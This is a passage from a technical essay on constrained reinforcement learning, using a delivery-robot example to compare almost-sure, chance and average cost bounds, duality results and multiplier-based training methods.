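The method relies on costs never being negative. The running total then can't fall, so a run that exceeds its budget stays over it, and checking $z_t$ at every step is equivalent to checking the total at the end.

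Suppose the robot makes four deliveries per run, with a budget of 2 and no discounting. It can take the fast route twice and the slow route twice. Its remaining budget then falls from 2 to 1 to 0 and stays there, and it earns an average of 7 per delivery in every run, the same as under the average bound in the first table. Requiring the bound to hold with certainty reduced the reward to 6 in that table only because each delivery was a separate run. Over a longer run, the robot can alternate between routes instead of tossing a coin.

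Knowing the remaining budget matters most when costs are uncertain. If the robot does more damage than usual on its first delivery, it can be careful for the rest of the run. Without that information, it has to be careful all the time.

Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best policy for a finite penalty depends only on the current state and the remaining budget. As the penalty grows, the best achievable value converges to its value under an infinite penalty. If the infinite-penalty problem has an optimal policy with finite cost, that policy also solves the almost-sure problem.

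The experiments used simulated pendulums, a robot arm and wheeled robots, with five training runs per method and 100 test trajectories. On the task of swinging a pendulum upright with a budget of 30, three standard algorithms that were given the remaining budget stayed within the limit on every test trajectory. Algorithms trained under an average bound exceeded the limit on some trajectories.

A second experiment shows that an average bound can be misleading even when only the starting position is random. The task was to balance a double pendulum with a budget of 40. Policies trained under an average bound concentrated on the task from some starting positions and on safety from others. They stayed within the budget on average, but on some trajectories they behaved much like a policy trained with no constraint. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from their own agent, it left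 part of the budget unused and did worse at the task.

The agent can also handle budgets it wasn't trained on. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although a few trajectories exceeded the budget. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 improved compliance.

The results were weaker on wheeled robots with many sensors. A few trajectories exceeded the limit, and average task performance was worse than under a bound on the average. A CVaR constraint, which Sootla and colleagues used to approximate an almost-sure limit, failed on the robot arm. It was fairly competitive on the wheeled robots but left a significant number of violations. Testing can't establish that a limit holds with probability 1, since even 100 trajectories without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%.

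Almost-sure budgets may also be impossible to meet, which is a more basic problem. If even the slow route has a one-in-a-million chance of serious damage, no policy satisfies the constraint, and the theorem about infinite penalties no longer applies. With a finite penalty, an agent that has used up its budget incurs the same penalty at every step whatever it does, so it has no reason to limit further damage.

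The method is also a scalarised reward with a fixed penalty, applied to an agent with better information. In the first table, a penalty of more than 4 for exceeding 0.5 units of damage makes the medium route the best choice. So the strictest kind of limit is one of the easiest to express in a single reward. The designer still has to choose the penalty. On the double pendulum, where task costs were between 0 and 1 per step, violations became rarer as the penalty rose from 0 to 100. Penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced a few more violations, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. The differences were small, so the penalty needs much less tuning than the fixed weights described earlier.

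Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, limit the cost of each action to the budget that remains. The agent can then rule out an action before taking it, instead of being penalised afterwards. But it may reach a state with no allowed action, such as when 0.1 of the budget remains and every action costs 0.5. Their algorithm assumes that the agent can then call an emergency stop, which returns it to the start and incurs a penalty. They acknowledge that human intervention can be expensive and that some hazardous settings need a different solution.

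Brantley and colleagues consider a budget that covers the whole of training, across all runs. This suits a fixed stock of a resource, where waste in early runs leaves less for later ones. If costs can be negative, as when a robot recharges its battery, the designer must also decide when the limit applies. The robot could finish within its energy budget and still have run out of power halfway through. McMahan calls a limit that must hold throughout the run an anytime constraint.

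### Rules about sequences and about what the agent could still do

Some requirements, such as rules about the order of events, are hard to express as totals. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules. $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond$ means "eventually", so $\Box(\text{pick up} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{deliver})$ means that the robot eventually delivers whatever it picks up. Wachi and colleagues leave such rules out of their comparison but consider them useful for putting human knowledge into training. One application is shielding, in which a separate program blocks actions that would break a rule.

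A designer can often convert these rules into average bounds. For example, suppose the robot must ring a bell before entering the workshop. The agent tracks whether it has rung the bell, and the designer counts a violation of 1 the first time it enters without having done so. The expected value of this count is the probability that the agent breaks the rule. More complicated rules need a longer record of progress. A rule that something must happen "eventually" is harder to convert because no single step breaks it, but adding a deadline solves the problem.

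Skalse and Abate describe a different kind of requirement, which they call modal. In a modal task, the agent is judged partly by what it could have done. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting state, even if the agent never does.

They prove that a single reward based on the current state and action typically can't express such tasks. For example, suppose a robot goes through a door and spends the rest of the run in the next room. In one building the door locks behind it, and in another it doesn't. The robot's states and actions are identical in both buildings, so every reward and cost based on them is the same, even though the robot can return only if the door is unlocked. A reward based on the whole run couldn't distinguish the two cases either, because the robot never tries to go back.

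If the designer knows how the building works, they can identify every state from which the robot can't return and treat those states as unsafe, which turns the rule into an ordinary state constraint. However, the designer has to work out a new list for every building, and an agent that is still learning doesn't have it. This matters because many learning algorithms assume that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues note that this is often false in practice, since an agent may be unable to recover from a catastrophic action. They cite a 2012 algorithm by Moldovan and Abbeel that drops the assumption and requires the agent to keep a way back to its safe starting state.

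### How hard these problems are to solve

Average bounds have a large computational advantage. For a known environment with finitely many states, finding the best randomised policy under average bounds is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. McMahan summarises results showing that this advantage is easily lost. If the policy has to be deterministic, even one average bound makes the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. With two bounds, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. Chance constraints and almost-sure budgets on total cost are NP-hard even for randomised policies.

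The knapsack problem illustrates the difference between limiting every run and limiting the average. A traveller wants to pack the most valuable selection of items that a bag can carry, given each item's value and weight. McMahan models this as an agent that considers one item per step and either takes it or leaves it. If the weight limit must hold in every run, the agent has to solve the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. If the limit applies only to the average weight, the agent can randomise, packing too much on some runs and less on others. Critics of average bounds dislike this randomisation, but it makes the problem easy to solve.

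McMahan's main result is that slightly relaxing the limits makes most of these problems tractable. McMahan's algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much as the best policy within the limits, while exceeding them by at most $\epsilon$. It covers average, chance and almost-sure constraints, and combinations of them. For a chance constraint, the policy may exceed both the budget and the allowed probability by up to $\epsilon$. McMahan describes this as the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints, which researchers had studied for more than a decade.

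The algorithm works by dividing up a budget. Suppose the agent has a budget $b$ for expected future cost. It chooses an action $a$ and a budget $b_{s'}$ for each state $s'$ that might come next, so that

$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b_{s'} \le b$$

After the move, the agent continues with the budget for the state it reached. Dividing the budget optimally among the possible next states is as hard as the knapsack problem. McMahan therefore rounds the budgets to multiples of a small unit and considers the next states one at a time. Rounding errors build up over steps and states, so the unit has to shrink as the number of steps or states grows.

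A polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use. With one constraint, the guaranteed running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states, and with two constraints it grows with the tenth. For a grid of 100 squares, these factors alone are $10^{12}$ and $10^{20}$. If the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that nearly meets them is NP-hard.

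These are worst-case results, and much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible running totals. A cap on the chance of ever entering an unsafe area needs only one extra bit, so it doubles the number of states and the problem is still a linear program. Rounding total damage to 100 levels gives 100 times as many states, which a neural network may well be able to handle. Three separate budgets with 100 levels each would give a million times as many. Sootla and colleagues list this growth as a limitation of their method, which they did not test with several constraints.

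### Chance constraints on real robots

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a humanoid robot and a small drone were meant to stay within a safe set of states for a whole ten-second run, with at most a 10% chance of leaving it for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. One can write this requirement directly as an average by scoring each run 1 if it was safe throughout and 0 otherwise. But training on this score tended to stall, possibly because it provides so little feedback.

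They therefore gave each step a cost and trained the robots under a bound on the average total per run, which was meant to imply the chance constraint. In a run of $N$ steps where the allowed chance of any unsafe step is $\delta$, an unsafe step costs $1 - \delta/N$ and a safe one costs $-\delta/N$. If the average total is at most zero, the average number of unsafe steps per run is at most $\delta$, and so is the chance of having any, by the inequality that Wachi and colleagues use. In practice, the cost was also adjusted to encourage the robots to keep away from the edge of the safe set.

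The implied limit is strict. The humanoid made 50 decisions per second, so a 10-second run had 500 steps and could include only 0.1 unsafe steps on average. If each lapse lasted half a second, or 25 steps, only one run in 250 could contain one. The original constraint allows a lapse in one run in ten.

But discounting weakens the guarantee, because unsafe steps late in the run count for less. Mestres and colleagues prove that the chance of a violation is then at most $\delta$ times the average of $\gamma^{-t}$ over the run. For 500 steps and their training discount factor of 0.99, this bound is about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety the robots achieved.

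The humanoid learned three skills in simulation, with five training runs for each:

- squatting, with the base of its body at least 0.4 metres above the ground;
- crawling, with its base and head no higher than 0.2 metres;
- walking, with its base at least 0.67 metres up and limits on tilt and balance.

Their algorithm starts from the update that a standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), would make, and changes that update if it would break a condition meant to keep the policy safe. In the walking task, it led to substantially fewer violations than PPO without a constraint and eventually earned a similar reward. In the squatting and crawling tasks, it stayed within the height limits, while PPO did not.

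For squatting, Mestres and colleagues also compared the approach with other ways of handling safety. It was safer than a version of PPO with a multiplier and performed about as well. It beat constrained policy optimisation, an older algorithm that restricts each update, on both safety and performance. PPO with a fixed safety penalty matched it when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

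The drone had to fly to changing targets while avoiding obstacles, some of which moved towards it. PPO with safety penalties earned a higher return but was less safe, and larger penalties made its training unstable. Mestres and colleagues concede that more careful tuning might have helped. Their method kept violations low throughout training and achieved a comparable return. The resulting policy avoided obstacles on the real drone without further training.

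These results support constrained training over untuned penalties, but they don't test whether a chance constraint is better than an average bound. Training directly on the chance of a violation stalled, and the policies that worked were trained on an average.

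## Whether tuned weights can reach the policy that a bound selects

A bound on average cost normally has a matching penalty weight, the value of the multiplier that balances task reward against cost. If only one policy maximises the weighted sum, the designer can find this weight once, drop the bound, and train an ordinary agent on the sum. For the delivery robot, however, infinitely many policies maximise it.

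### The delivery robot at a weight of 6

With a limit of 0.5, the robot does best by taking the fast route on half of its deliveries and the slow one on the rest, which earns 7 on average. Under a weighted sum, the three routes score as follows:

| Weight on damage | Fast | Medium | Slow | Best policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 | Always fast |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Fast, slow and every mixture of the two |
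| 7 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | Always slow |

The even mixture is optimal only at a weight of exactly 6, where it ties with policies whose average damage is anything from 0 to 1. An agent trained at that weight might always take the fast route, which does twice the permitted damage, or always take the slow one, which earns 3 units less reward than the mixture. The same weight corresponds to every limit between 0 and 1, so nobody could infer the designer's limit from it.

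A plot of the best average reward against the limit $d$ shows when this happens. For the robot, the plot is the straight line $4 + 6d$ between the slow route and the fast one, and the matching weight is the slope of the line. If the medium route earned 8 instead of 6, it would lie above that line, and the plot would have a corner there. Any weight between 4 and 8 would then select the medium route, so at a limit of 0.5 a tuned weight would select the same policy as the bound. At a limit of 0.75, the best policy would again be a mixture, now of the fast and medium routes, and a weight of 4 would again leave a tie between them.

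In any finite MDP with one cost, the graph of the best achievable reward against the cost limit consists of finitely many straight segments. A weighted sum can single out only the corners, and a limit that affects the outcome usually falls between two of them.

The practical harm depends on how far apart the corners are. Suppose the robot carries 100 equally common kinds of parcel, and the fast route's advantage over the slow one is spread evenly from 5 to 7 across them. As the weight rises from 5 to 7, the robot switches one kind at a time to the slow route, and average damage falls in steps of 0.01. Some weight therefore brings average damage within 0.01 of any limit, which would satisfy most designers, although an error of 0.1 in the weight would still change the damage by about 0.05. Ties matter most when a few decisions account for most of the cost.

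### The zero duality gap

The general relation between weights and limits follows from the linear program over occupancy measures. With the average bounds included, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\omega \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} \omega(s,a)\, r(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a \omega(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{x,b} P(s \mid x,b)\,\omega(x,b) \quad \text{for every } s, \\
& \sum_{s,a} \omega(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d_i \quad \text{for every } i.
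\end{aligned}
$$

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original. Here the dual has a number $v(s)$ for each state and a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each bound:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{v,\ \lambda \ge 0}\quad & (1-\gamma)\Bigl[\sum_s \mu(s)\,v(s) + \sum_i \lambda_i d_i\Bigr] \\
\text{subject to}\quad & v(s) \ge r(s,a) - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') \quad \text{for every } s, a.
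\end{aligned}
$$

For fixed multipliers, the smallest $v$ that satisfies these inequalities is the best return available from each state under the summed reward $r - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$. Solving the dual therefore means searching over weights and solving an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem for each set.

Write $g(\lambda)$ for the best value of the Lagrangian at a given multiplier. It is never below the best return under the bound, because a feasible policy's Lagrangian is at least its task return. The difference between the lowest value of $g$ and the best return under the bound is the duality gap. For the delivery robot,

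$$g(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 10 - 0.5\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 6 \\ 4 + 0.5\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 6 \end{cases}$$

The minimum is 7, at $\lambda = 6$. This equals the reward of the even mixture, so the gap is zero.

Linear programming guarantees a zero gap for every finite problem that has a feasible policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, extend the result to continuous states and actions. They assume that all rewards are bounded and that some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which mathematicians call Slater's condition. Their proof, written here for one cost, runs as follows:

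1. Let $R(d)$ be the best task return under the limit $d$. Take two limits, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and a best policy for each.
2. The set of achievable occupancy measures is convex, so for any $p$ between 0 and 1 some policy spends its time exactly as a $p$ to $1-p$ mixture of those two would.
3. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure. The new policy's cost is therefore at most $p\,d_1 + (1-p)\,d_2$, and its task return is $p\,R(d_1) + (1-p)\,R(d_2)$.
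4. The best return under the limit $p\,d_1 + (1-p)\,d_2$ is at least that high, so the graph of $R$ never sags below a straight line between two of its points.
5. A graph with this property has a straight line resting on top of it at the chosen limit. The slope of that line is the matching weight.

Slater's condition ensures that the line in step 5 is not vertical. Without it, reward could rise infinitely fast as the limit is first loosened, and no finite weight would match the limit. Finite problems don't need the condition. For example, a damage limit of zero violates it because no policy can do less than zero damage, yet any weight above 6 still makes the delivery robot take the slow route.

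Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and limits trace the same Pareto front, although they think limits are often considerably simpler to specify. The conclusion holds for outcomes under randomised policies, and it requires all the signals to share a discount factor and the transition probabilities to be fixed. When the discount factors differ, even checking feasibility can be NP-hard, according to a theorem by Eugene Feinberg cited in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem with uncertain transitions in which the duality gap is positive, and removing the uncertainty closes the gap. Uncertain transitions can cause trouble because the action probabilities that make a stationary policy match a mixture (Step 2) depend on the transitions,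 so a policy that matches the mixture in one possible environment may not match it in another.

### Why the matching weight is not enough

A zero gap means that the two problems have the same best value, but a policy that is optimal for the weighted sum may still fail to solve the constrained problem. Csaba Szepesvári calls confusing equal values with equal solutions "the scalarization fallacy" in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

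Szepesvári points out that maximising a weighted sum of rewards is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas some constrained problems have only randomised solutions. In those cases, any deterministic policy that maximises the weighted sum fails to solve the constrained problem.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock, paper, scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability one third, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does, so every strategy is a best reply. But only the even mixture prevents Bob from gaining by changing his strategy. The delivery robot is in Alice's position. With the multiplier fixed at 6, always taking the fast route gives a Lagrangian of 7, the same as mixing the routes evenly. If the multiplier could then change, it would rise, and the fast route's score would fall. The multiplier would stay at 6 only if the average damage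 were exactly 0.5.

A policy that is optimal at the matching weight solves the constrained problem if it is also feasible and uses up the allowance for every cost whose multiplier is above zero. Both conditions refer to the limit, so the designer still needs the limit after finding the weight.

With a single cost, the limit is also enough to repair the tie. The designer trains one policy at a weight slightly below the matching one and another slightly above it, measures their costs $c_{\text{high}}$ and $c_{\text{low}}$, and at the start of each run follows the costlier policy with probability

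$$p = \frac{d - c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}}}$$

For the robot these costs are 1 and 0, so $p = 0.5$. This is a good way to use a weighted sum, but it is still a way of solving the constrained problem, because the designer had to state $d$.

When Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and two colleagues proved the zero-gap theorem in 2019, they wrote that algorithms which adjust multipliers during training converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. Their 2021 paper, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, is the better guide to what a trained agent will do. It states that such methods do not, in general, converge to an optimal policy. It proves that the constrained problem's optimal policies are a subset of the policies that are optimal at the best multipliers, and that the subset can be much smaller.

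### How much randomisation a bound requires

An optimal policy under a bound seldom has to randomise much. Szepesvári restates a result from Altman's book that in a finite problem with $n$ average bounds, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most $n$ states.

The reason is that a linear program with an optimal solution has one at a corner of the feasible region, and a corner solution has no more positive entries than the program has equations and bounds. The program above has one equation per state and one inequality per bound, so at most $|S| + n$ state-action pairs have a positive share of time. Every state that the agent visits needs at least one of these pairs, which leaves at most $n$ for additional actions. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves and three bounds, the agent would randomise on at most three squares. In the example with 100 kinds of parcel, a limit of 0.505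 would require randomising for only one kind.

Even a little randomness can be hard to defend. Szepesvári gives the examples of a self-driving car and a website that randomly decides what each customer sees. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers make such decisions reproducible, but somebody still has to explain to the person affected why a random choice went against them.

However, a policy that doesn't randomise can earn much less on the task, as Szepesvári's two-state example shows with numbers added. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.51 and on the right otherwise, and only its first action counts. Starting on the right earns 1 on both the task and a second signal. Moving there from the left earns 1 on the task but $-1$ on the second signal, and staying on the left earns 0 on both. The second signal must average at least 0.

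| Policy when on the left | Task reward | Second signal | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1 | −0.02 | No |
| Move 96% of the time | 0.98 | 0 | Yes |
| Always stay | 0.49 | 0.49 | Yes |

Always moving misses the requirement by 0.02, so a deterministic agent has to stay. That loses half the reward, while randomising loses only 2% of it.

### Policies that may not randomise

If the delivery robot must use the same route every time, its best choice under a limit of 0.5 is the medium route, which earns 6. No weight $w$ selects that route, because it would have to score at least as high as both alternatives. It matches or beats the fast route only if $6 - 0.5w \ge 10 - w$, so $w$ must be at least 8. It matches or beats the slow route only if $6 - 0.5w \ge 4$, so $w$ must be at most 4.

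The medium route is on the Pareto front, since neither of the other routes dominates it, but it lies in a dent, which researchers in multi-objective learning call a concave part of the front. It falls below the line between the fast and slow routes, which passes through a reward of 7 at 0.5 units of damage. A weighted sum selects the first outcomes that a straight edge touches as it moves in from above, so it can't select a route in a dent. The zero-gap theorem also doesn't hold for deterministic policies, because the lowest value of $g$ is still 7 while the best permitted reward is 6, which leaves a gap of 1.

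This is the clearest case of a limit selecting a route that a weighted sum cannot, but a multiplier doesn't help to find that route. At every value of the multiplier, an agent that solves the weighted problem exactly takes the fast or the slow route. A designer who wants the medium route needs a different kind of search or a nonlinear penalty, such as the fixed penalty for exceeding 0.5 units described earlier.

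Szepesvári sketches a proof that the deterministic problem is NP-hard in general. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a famously hard puzzle that asks whether a tour of a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start. Treat the points as states and the connections as actions, and give a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves the starting point. A deterministic agent that comes back every $m$ steps earns

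$$1 + \gamma^m + \gamma^{2m} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^m}$$

and it can't visit any point twice on the way round. Now impose a lower and an upper bound that together require a return of exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, where $N$ is the number of points. A deterministic policy can meet both bounds only by completing a full tour, so anyone who could always tell whether such a policy exists could also solve the puzzle.

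A randomised agent can achieve the required return without completing a tour. With four points and $\gamma = 0.5$, the required return is $16/15$. An agent that goes back to its starting point every two steps earns $4/3$, and one that never goes back earns 1. If the network allows both, an agent that picks the two-step loop with probability $1/5$ and otherwise never goes back earns exactly $16/15$ on average.

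### A strongly polynomial algorithm

Szepesvári's 2020 post ended with open questions, including whether finite CMDPs with a fixed discount factor have a strongly polynomial algorithm.

Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that mathematicians have long known that linear programs are solvable in weakly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits in the data as well as with the size of the program. If somebody measured the robot's transition probabilities to 20 decimal places instead of 2, the ellipsoid method, which first gave such a guarantee, could need more operations. A strongly polynomial algorithm has an operation count bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints alone.

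On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts says it resolves one of the two big open problems in optimisation. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also lists the discovery.

The answer to Szepesvári's question is therefore yes. Writing a finite CMDP as a linear program takes a polynomial number of operations, and so does recovering the policy from its solution, which needs one division per state-action pair. The answer is more general than the question because the discount factor doesn't have to be fixed and is only one more number in the program. Since the program contains the limits, its solution gives a policy that meets them without further tie-breaking.

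This settles a question about worst cases in problems small enough to write out in full. The deterministic problem remains NP-hard.

### Neural networks and the cosine example

In deep learning, the designer adjusts a network's parameters rather than an occupancy measure. A fixed weight can then fail even at its theoretically correct value. Ramirez and colleagues show this with the one-variable problem of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \epsilon$.

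Take $\epsilon = 0.6$. The objective falls as $x$ rises, so the solution is the largest permitted value, $x = \arcsin 0.6 \approx 0.64$, where the objective is 0.8. With a fixed penalty weight $c$, training would instead minimise $\cos x + c \sin x$:

- for any $c$ below 1, the minimum is at $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x = 1$ and the limit is broken;
- for any $c$ above 1, the minimum is at $x = 0$, which satisfies the limit with a lot to spare but has an objective of 1;
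- at $c = 1$, both ends are minima and everything in between is worse.

The multiplier at the constrained solution is $\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2} = 0.75$. With this value as the fixed weight, the penalised objective is 0.75 at $\pi/2$, 1 at zero and 1.25 at the constrained solution, which is therefore the worst point in the range.

Ramirez and colleagues add that fixed weights work if the objective and the constraints are convex and the designer knows the multipliers. Otherwise, the weights can reach only the convex parts of the trade-off curve. A designer can't easily check whether the curve is convex near the limit, because finding the curve there requires solving the constrained problem.

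The gap between the best value of the Lagrangian, 0.4, and 0.8 doesn't contradict the zero-gap theorem, because $x$ is a single number here and can't be a mixture. Suppose $x$ is the setting of a dial on a machine, $\cos x$ is the task loss and $\sin x$ is the damage. If the machine can randomise, it can turn the dial to $\pi/2$ on 60% of runs and to 0 on the rest. Its average damage is then 0.6 and its average loss is 0.4, half the loss of the best fixed setting, which closes the gap. The matching weight is 1, at which the settings 0 and $\pi/2$ have the same weighted sum of loss and damage. The cosine example is like the delivery robot's problem without randomisation, and $x \approx 0.64$ corresponds to the medium route.

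A trained policy could resemble either case. Paternain and colleagues show that the duality gap stays small if the network can approximate every possible policy closely enough. If a policy's action probabilities in each state differ from the target policy's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total, the two policies' occupancy measures differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

But the condition is hard to meet. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 1 on the difference between two occupancy measures, which is half the largest possible difference of 2. Many robot controllers fail the condition however large the network is, because they draw each action from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network, and a normal distribution can't put 60% of its probability at one end of the action's range and 40% at the other. Even a controller that can represent the right mixture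 may not learn it, since the theorem assumes that the agent finds the best policy for each weight, and gradient training may stop at a local optimum.

Ramirez and colleagues recovered the constrained solution of the cosine problem with a multiplier at every limit they tried. They had to update the multiplier with a PI controller, a rule from control engineering that responds to both the present violation and the accumulated one. The response to the present violation also had to be strong enough. Unlike a fixed weight, the multiplier then rises as soon as $x$ moves past the solution and falls as soon as $x$ drops below it, which pushes $x$ back.

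### Letting the reward change during training

If no fixed reward singles out the right policy, one can instead use a sequence of rewards and average the policies they produce. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a weight of 5.9, and after each round the weight changes by 0.4 times damage minus 0.5. At 5.9 the robot takes the fast route, and the weight rises to 6.1. It then takes the slow route, and the weight falls back to 5.9. The average over rounds is an even mixture of the two routes, which is the right policy even though no single round produces it.

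The same idea extends to any objective that is a convex function of the occupancy measure, such as staying close to an expert's behaviour or visiting all states as evenly as possible. Suppose the agent should minimise such a function $f$. By a standard result called Fenchel duality,

$$f(\omega) = \max_{y}\ \bigl[\, y \cdot \omega - f^*(y) \,\bigr]$$

where $f^*$ is another convex function, the conjugate of $f$. Minimising $f$ is therefore a game. One player picks a cost $y(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action, and the other picks a policy to keep the total cost low. For any fixed $y$, the second player faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. An average bound is the special case in which $f$ is infinite outside the limit, and the first player's choice reduces to a multiplier.

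The drawback of averaging is that the agent can follow the average policy only by picking one of its past policies at random at the start of each run and sticking to it. Averaging their action probabilities state by state would give different shares of time, as in the earlier example of tossing a coin once or at every step. Averaging the networks' parameters wouldn't work in general either. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the designer therefore has to store the whole sequence of parameters, which is impractical for large networks.

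### Giving the agent its multipliers

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid storing old policies by adding the multipliers to what the agent observes. Their motivating example is an undiscounted patrol task with three states, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ the agent must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either it can stay or return to $R_0$. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much as possible in $R_0$. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each state.

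A weighted sum pays 1 in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in $R_2$:

| Weights | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returns to $R_0$ at every opportunity, so half of its time is there |
| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | Stays in $R_1$ forever |
| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and above $\lambda_1$ | Stays in $R_2$ forever |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything, since every policy earns the same |

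At the matching weights, the patrol agent receives a reward of 1 at every step whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn from. This is worse than the delivery robot's tie, which at least excluded the medium route.

Their method separates training from use:

1. During training, draw states and multipliers at random, and train a single policy $\pi(a \mid s, \lambda)$ to maximise the weighted reward for whichever multipliers it observes. Any standard algorithm will do.
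2. In use, start with all multipliers at zero and run the policy for a fixed number of steps.
3. Raise the multiplier of each requirement that the agent fell short of in those steps and lower the others, but never below zero.
4. Continue from the current state with the new multipliers, and keep repeating steps 2 and 3 for as long as the agent operates.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the resulting behaviour satisfies every constraint in the long run with probability 1, and that its average task reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size of the multiplier updates. They assume bounded rewards, Slater's condition and unbiased estimates of the agent's performance. The guarantee covers the whole trajectory, not any single policy along it. If the designer stopped updating the multipliers and kept the policy for their last values, the patrol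 agent might stay in one state forever.

As long as the multipliers stay above zero, each one is proportional to the shortfall that the agent has built up so far. A large enough shortfall makes the agent switch behaviour, so it alternates between policies over time and doesn't need to choose between them at random.

A long-run guarantee can still allow early violations of the bound. Suppose the delivery robot uses this method with the earlier step size of 0.4, updating after each delivery. Its multiplier begins at 0 and rises by 0.2 with every fast delivery, so it reaches 6 after 30 deliveries, which do 30 units of damage against an allowance of 15. The robot then alternates, and its average damage approaches 0.5, but it never offsets the extra 15 units. Starting the multiplier near 6 would avoid this, if the designer knew to do so. A larger step size would also shorten the period of excess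 damage, but would weaken the guarantee on task reward.

In the larger of the two experiments, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. All 100 test runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements, and on average the agent exceeded them comfortably. But the task reward was zero everywhere, so the experiment tested whether the agent could satisfy the constraints, not how much reward it would give up to do so.

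The method resembles the remaining-budget approach of Sootla and colleagues, which also gives the agent a running record of its costs. But exceeding the budget under this method brings no large fixed penalty and only makes further costs less attractive. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) combines elements of both. Its agent tracks the cumulative cost in its state, and each step's reward includes a bounded adjustment that depends on how the step changed that total. An agent that exceeds its budget can therefore still recover, which suits a bound on a long-run average.

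## Whether training meets the limit

A constrained problem can have a good solution that training never reaches. A policy may also meet the limit at one time or place but not at another. A delivery robot may break hundreds of things during training before it learns to stay within the damage limit, and a robot that stays within the limit in the building where it trained may exceed it in another.

### The standard algorithm

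Most methods for average bounds use the multiplier updates described earlier. In each round, they estimate the current policy's return on every signal, train the policy on the reward minus the weighted costs, and then adjust each multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues point out that fixed weights are the special case in which the multipliers' step size is zero.

The policy and the multipliers may never settle, but if they do, the policy meets its limits. This is because a multiplier stops moving only when its cost equals the limit, or when the multiplier is zero and the cost is below the limit.

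### Why the last policy can oscillate

Szepesvári demonstrates the problem in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* with a single state and two actions. Let $x$ be the probability of the first action. That action costs the agent 1 on the task, but the agent has to take it at least half of the time. The problem is to minimise $x$ subject to $x \ge 1/2$, so the answer is $1/2$. The Lagrangian is

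$$L(x,\lambda) = x + \lambda\left(\tfrac12 - x\right)$$

The agent lowers $x$ when the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 1 and raises it when $\lambda$ is above 1. The multiplier rises when $x$ is below $1/2$ and falls when $x$ is above it. If $x$ starts below $1/2$, the multiplier climbs past 1 and the agent then raises $x$. The multiplier is still above 1 when $x$ reaches $1/2$, so $x$ overshoots. The multiplier then falls below 1, and $x$ overshoots in the other direction.

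Write $u = x - 1/2$ and $v = \lambda - 1$ for the distances from the solution. With the same step size $\alpha$ for both, the updates are

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \alpha v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - \alpha u_t$$

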